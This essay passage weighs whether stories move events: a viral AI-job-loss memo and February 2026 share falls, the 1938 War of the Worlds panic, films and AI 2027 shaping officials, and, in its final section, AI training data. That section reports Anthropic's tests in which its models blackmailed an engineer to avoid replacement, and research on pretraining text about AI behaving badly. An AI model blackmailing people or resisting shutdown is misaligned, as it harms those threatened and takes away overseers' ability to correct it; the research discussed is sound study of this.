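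Shares had fallen for similar reasons before the memo existed. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traces a series of falls to the release of some Anthropic products on 30 January. Choe's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 1.6 per cent on 12 February, when investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm. That was a bigger fall than the one eleven days later, after the memo.

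The timing on the Monday also counts against the memo as a cause. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose, although anyone frightened by the memo on Sunday night could have sold at the opening. The same objection applies to the tariffs, which Trump had announced on the Saturday. The memo may have reached more traders during the morning, partly because Michael Burry, an investor famous for foreseeing the American housing crash, promoted it on X. Sosnick wrote at 12.56 p.m. that the fear had already spread from software to financial shares, so the midday news about COBOL is unlikely to explain all the losses.

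### Separating one story from the rest

An event study starts by estimating what a share would have done on an ordinary day. Researchers look at several months of earlier prices and fit two numbers. Beta (β) is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and alpha (α) is its average return when the market does not move. They then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

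American Express fell by 7.2 per cent on 23 February, while the market fell by 1.0 per cent. If, for illustration, its alpha is 0 and its beta is 1.2, its expected return was −1.2 per cent and its abnormal return was −6.0 per cent. If the part of its daily movement that the market does not explain has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the abnormal return was four standard deviations below zero. Something other than the market almost certainly pushed the stock down that day.

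The calculation cannot identify what caused the falls. A researcher could compare companies named in the memo with close rivals that it left out. If the named payment companies had abnormal falls of 6 per cent and the unnamed ones 4 per cent, being named might account for 2 percentage points. This comparison would miss part of the memo's effect, because a reader persuaded that card fees were doomed would also sell shares in the unnamed companies. If the memo lowered the whole market, subtracting the market's fall would also remove some of the memo's effect. Minute-by-minute prices would help, since they could show which shares fell before Anthropic's announcement.

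Nobody seems to have published an event study of the memo. The closest study, by Gong (2026) in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, examines the COBOL news. It compares eight companies that maintain old software and sixteen financial companies that may depend on it with a benchmark of seven large software firms. Over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February, the maintenance companies lost 6.39 per cent relative to the benchmark and the financial companies lost 2.61 per cent.

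Gong centres the study on 24 February, but most of the movement came a day earlier. Excluding 23 February, the maintenance companies' relative loss was 0.92 per cent, and the financial companies gained 0.26 per cent. By subtraction, the relative falls on 23 February were about 5.5 points for the maintenance companies and 2.9 points for the financial companies. That was both the first trading day after the memo appeared and the day of the COBOL news, so Gong cannot attribute the fall to either.

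Gong's choice of companies makes the two causes even harder to separate. The financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which the memo names as victims. The benchmark includes ServiceNow, whose troubles take up several paragraphs of the memo. If the memo pushed ServiceNow down, Gong's figures understate the fall in the other groups. Gong calls the exercise exploratory and did not design it to test the memo.

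The memo probably contributed to the falls in payment and delivery shares, where its argument was specific and the closing reports mention few other causes. It contributed little to the falls in IBM and CrowdStrike. The S&P 500 lost only 1 per cent, on a day that also brought a tariff increase and a separate alarm about Anthropic's products, so the memo must have caused less than that, and there is no published estimate of how much. It may have affected which shares people sold more than how many, because investors had spent weeks looking for the next industry that AI might damage and the memo listed candidates.

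A fall in price also does not prove that anyone believed the story. A trader who thought the memo was nonsense might still sell American Express because he expected it to frighten others.

### Do investors demand payment for AI risk?

Economists call a risk "priced" if investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* measured how much the Wall Street Journal covered four kinds of AI risk each day between 2016 and 2025, then estimated how sensitive each company's shares were to unexpected changes in that coverage.

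Only the misinformation category carried a reliable premium. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than the least sensitive, or roughly 6 or 7 per cent a year, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. But the category's name is misleading, because its peaks came mostly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Investors may have been responding to the prospect of clearer rules rather than to false information.

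The category that includes job losses had no reliable premium. It also covers energy use and data-centre construction, which help some companies and hurt others, so the effects could cancel out. The data end two months before the memo appeared. They suggest that investors were not already demanding a steady reward for bearing the kind of risk the memo describes, but a risk without a premium can still move prices when an alarming story makes people notice it.

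### Was the argument any good?

Flight (2026) replied to the memo for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 24 February. Flight noted that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year and that surveys showed no sudden increase in the daily use of AI at work. This was good evidence against an immediate collapse, but the memo places the sharp drop in job advertisements at the end of 2026 and says the spiral has not begun. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, obscured this timing by writing that the memo insists such jobs are "currently collapsing".

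Flight's criticisms of the spiral itself are stronger. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than firms now use. As demand grew, the price of that power could rise until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would slow the spiral. The memo assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper.

He also objected that money saved on wages does not disappear. In the memo's example, employees lose $30 million, half of which goes to AI suppliers while half stays with the company. If the employees would have spent 90 per cent of that money and the new recipients spend or invest 60 per cent, total spending falls by $9 million, not $27 million. Flight accepts that owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, so the two sides disagree mainly about the size of this gap and whether governments would fill it.

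His argument from national accounts is less decisive. He correctly says that measured output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses, because every sale is also somebody's purchase. But most of the memo's story is consistent with this, because companies are still buying huge amounts of computing equipment during the boom, and output then shrinks in 2027.

Other critics found some support for the memo in history. Lichtenberg reports a discussion of "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation in which output per person grew while wages stagnated. This period shows that workers can wait a long time to benefit from a new technology. The memo's argument also depends on that delay causing the economy to contract, which Engels' pause does not show.

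Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, copied the format but reached the opposite result, with unemployment of 3.1 per cent in June 2028. Scenario writers can choose assumptions that lead to either future, so a vivid account of one doesn't show how likely it is. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) formally models a similar slump. In its simulations, rapid adoption can cause a crisis, but the depth depends on how quickly new work for people appears and what governments do. It also lists signs to watch for until 2028, so that the theory can be tested against events.

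By June 2026 unemployment was 4.2 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026). That month Citrini (2026), in *Macro Memo*, told its subscribers that it was still "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and shares. Neither fact rules out a crisis in 2028, but the second suggests that Citrini did not treat its own February scenario as a reason to sell everything.

### The Martians of 1938

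Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* is the classic example of fiction that is supposed to have caused a panic. CBS broadcast it on 30 October 1938, and much of the first half took the form of news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers described terrified crowds across the country.

The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the story academic support in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). He estimated that 6 million people heard the programme, about 1.7 million of them took it for news, and about 1.2 million of those were frightened or disturbed. The figures came partly from a poll held six weeks later, after the press had widely reported a panic, so some people may have wrongly remembered being part of it. The 1.2 million also included everyone who was disturbed by the broadcast, whether or not they ran into the street.

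Later historians found much less panic. In *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow cite a ratings company's telephone survey of about 5,000 households during the broadcast. Only 2 per cent were listening to the programme, and none of them said they were listening to news. Pooley and Socolow argue that newspapers had a motive to portray radio as dangerous because they had lost advertising to it. A. Brad Schwartz read around 2,000 letters from listeners to Welles and the American broadcasting regulator. In *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), he concluded that some people were frightened but very few fled, and that many of the frightened had thought the invaders were German.

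Past cases give a reason to distrust claims about the power of stories. A radio play that terrified the nation or a blog post that sank Wall Street makes a better headline than a mix of causes. In both cases, the first accounts relied on timing and a few striking examples, and an independent measure made the effect look smaller or less certain.

The two cases differ. Exchanges recorded the fall in prices on 23 February, so only its cause is in doubt, whereas the 1938 panic itself is in doubt. Some of Welles's listeners were also deceived about what was happening, but no investor can have thought it was already June 2028. If the memo moved prices, it was because people found its argument plausible or expected others to.

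### Presidents and a vice-president

When people say that a film changed government policy, they may mean that an official watched it, asked a question because of it, or acted differently because of it. Reporters often have evidence only that the official watched the film, but write as if it changed what the official did.

The strongest case is John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lou Cannon, a journalist and biographer of Reagan, described how the president then retold the plot to members of Congress. In the fullest account, Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether such a thing could really happen, and Vessey told him a week later that the problem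 was much worse than he thought.

Reagan watched the film, and it prompted him to ask a question. In September 1984 he signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers. The film probably helped to start the review that led to the directive, but the directive came 15 months later, and other people were pressing for the same thing. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about break-ins since 1967, and in the summer of 1983 teenagers from Milwaukee got into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere.

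The film's writers had consulted Ware, so the warning that reached Reagan came partly from an expert whom officials could have listened to 16 years earlier. Like the ITV drama about the Post Office, the film gave politicians a reason to act on something specialists already knew. The directive dealt with intruders but not with the film's other danger, a computer that cannot distinguish a game from a war.

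The claim about *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is weaker. It comes from an Associated Press report of October 2023, when Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said he and Biden had watched the film together at Camp David. In its opening scenes, the AI villain tricks a submarine's crew and kills them. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

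Reed was there when Biden watched the film, and his remark is reasonable evidence that it increased Biden's concern. But he did not say that Biden asked for anything because of it. The White House had announced on 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, that it was preparing an order, and Biden had met AI researchers in June. The same report describes how aides showed him fake images of himself and a cloned voice. The order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content have more to do with those demonstrations than with the film's plot.

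The third case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, and the American and Chinese governments race each other. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other the Americans slow down in time. Many readers took the title as a firm forecast, although Kokotajlo's own median estimate was a year later. A critic who writes as titotal objected that the model behind the dates predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable present systems were. Kokotajlo's team accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

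In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in a recorded interview that he had read "AI 2027", which is good evidence that he did. Douthat asked whether the United States would pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Douthat raised the question, so the interview does not show that the scenario led Vance to raise it himself.

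There is no public evidence that Vance acted differently either. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan that called for winning the race and reducing regulation. Vance may have argued for caution in private, or *AI 2027* may have made him want to race harder. Only records of what he advised before and after reading it could show whether it influenced him.

### Stories in the training data

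Language models learn from enormous collections of text, including novels, film scripts and arguments about both. In 2026 Anthropic said it believed that the blackmail by its models in the company's 2025 tests originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself.

A model first learns to predict what comes next in text, which may include thousands of accounts of a machine that finds out someone plans to switch it off and fights back. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, but that training may contain few situations in which the assistant faces replacement. A model tested in such a situation could therefore follow the pattern in those accounts.

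Anthropic's evidence was mainly about how to prevent the misbehaviour. Its newer models no longer resorted to blackmail in the test. It found that training models on documents about the principles it wants them to follow, and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably, reduced misbehaviour even though this material did not resemble the test. Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct also worked better than showing it examples alone.

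Stories about good AI might improve a model even if it learned to blackmail from something other than stories about bad AI, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Thrillers and court reports contain many examples of people using knowledge of an affair to protect their jobs, so a model could have learned the tactic from them without ever reading about HAL.

Another possible explanation is that training a model to complete tasks rewards it for getting round obstacles, including attempts to switch it off. Researchers were making this argument about loss of control before language models existed. If this is right, removing every story about evil machines from the training data would not remove the danger. Critics can also point out that blaming novelists is convenient for a company that chose the data and designed the training, though Anthropic acknowledged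 that its later training had failed to correct the behaviour.

A proper test would change only the stories. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues came close to this by training fairly small language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Models trained on more text about AI behaving badly made more bad choices in short written scenarios. Extra text about AI behaving well cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Training the models as assistants shrank these differences but did not eliminate them.

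This is much better evidence that writing about AI can influence AI, but it does not show that fiction caused the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, a far larger model acting in a simulated office. Much of the added text was also synthetic, and online discussion of AI risk includes research papers and news reports as well as stories. To isolate the effect of fiction, a developer would have to train one model without stories about evil machines, another without factual discussion of AI risk, and a third without stories about human blackmailers, then give all three the same test.

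A cheaper experiment would change the test rather than the training. Researchers could tell the model that it is playing a human employee who is about to lose his job to another person, and keep the emails about the affair. If the model threatened the engineer just as often, stories about evil AI would be a poor explanation. If the threats almost stopped, Anthropic's account would look more likely, though the model might also have learned separate rules for people and machines in later training.
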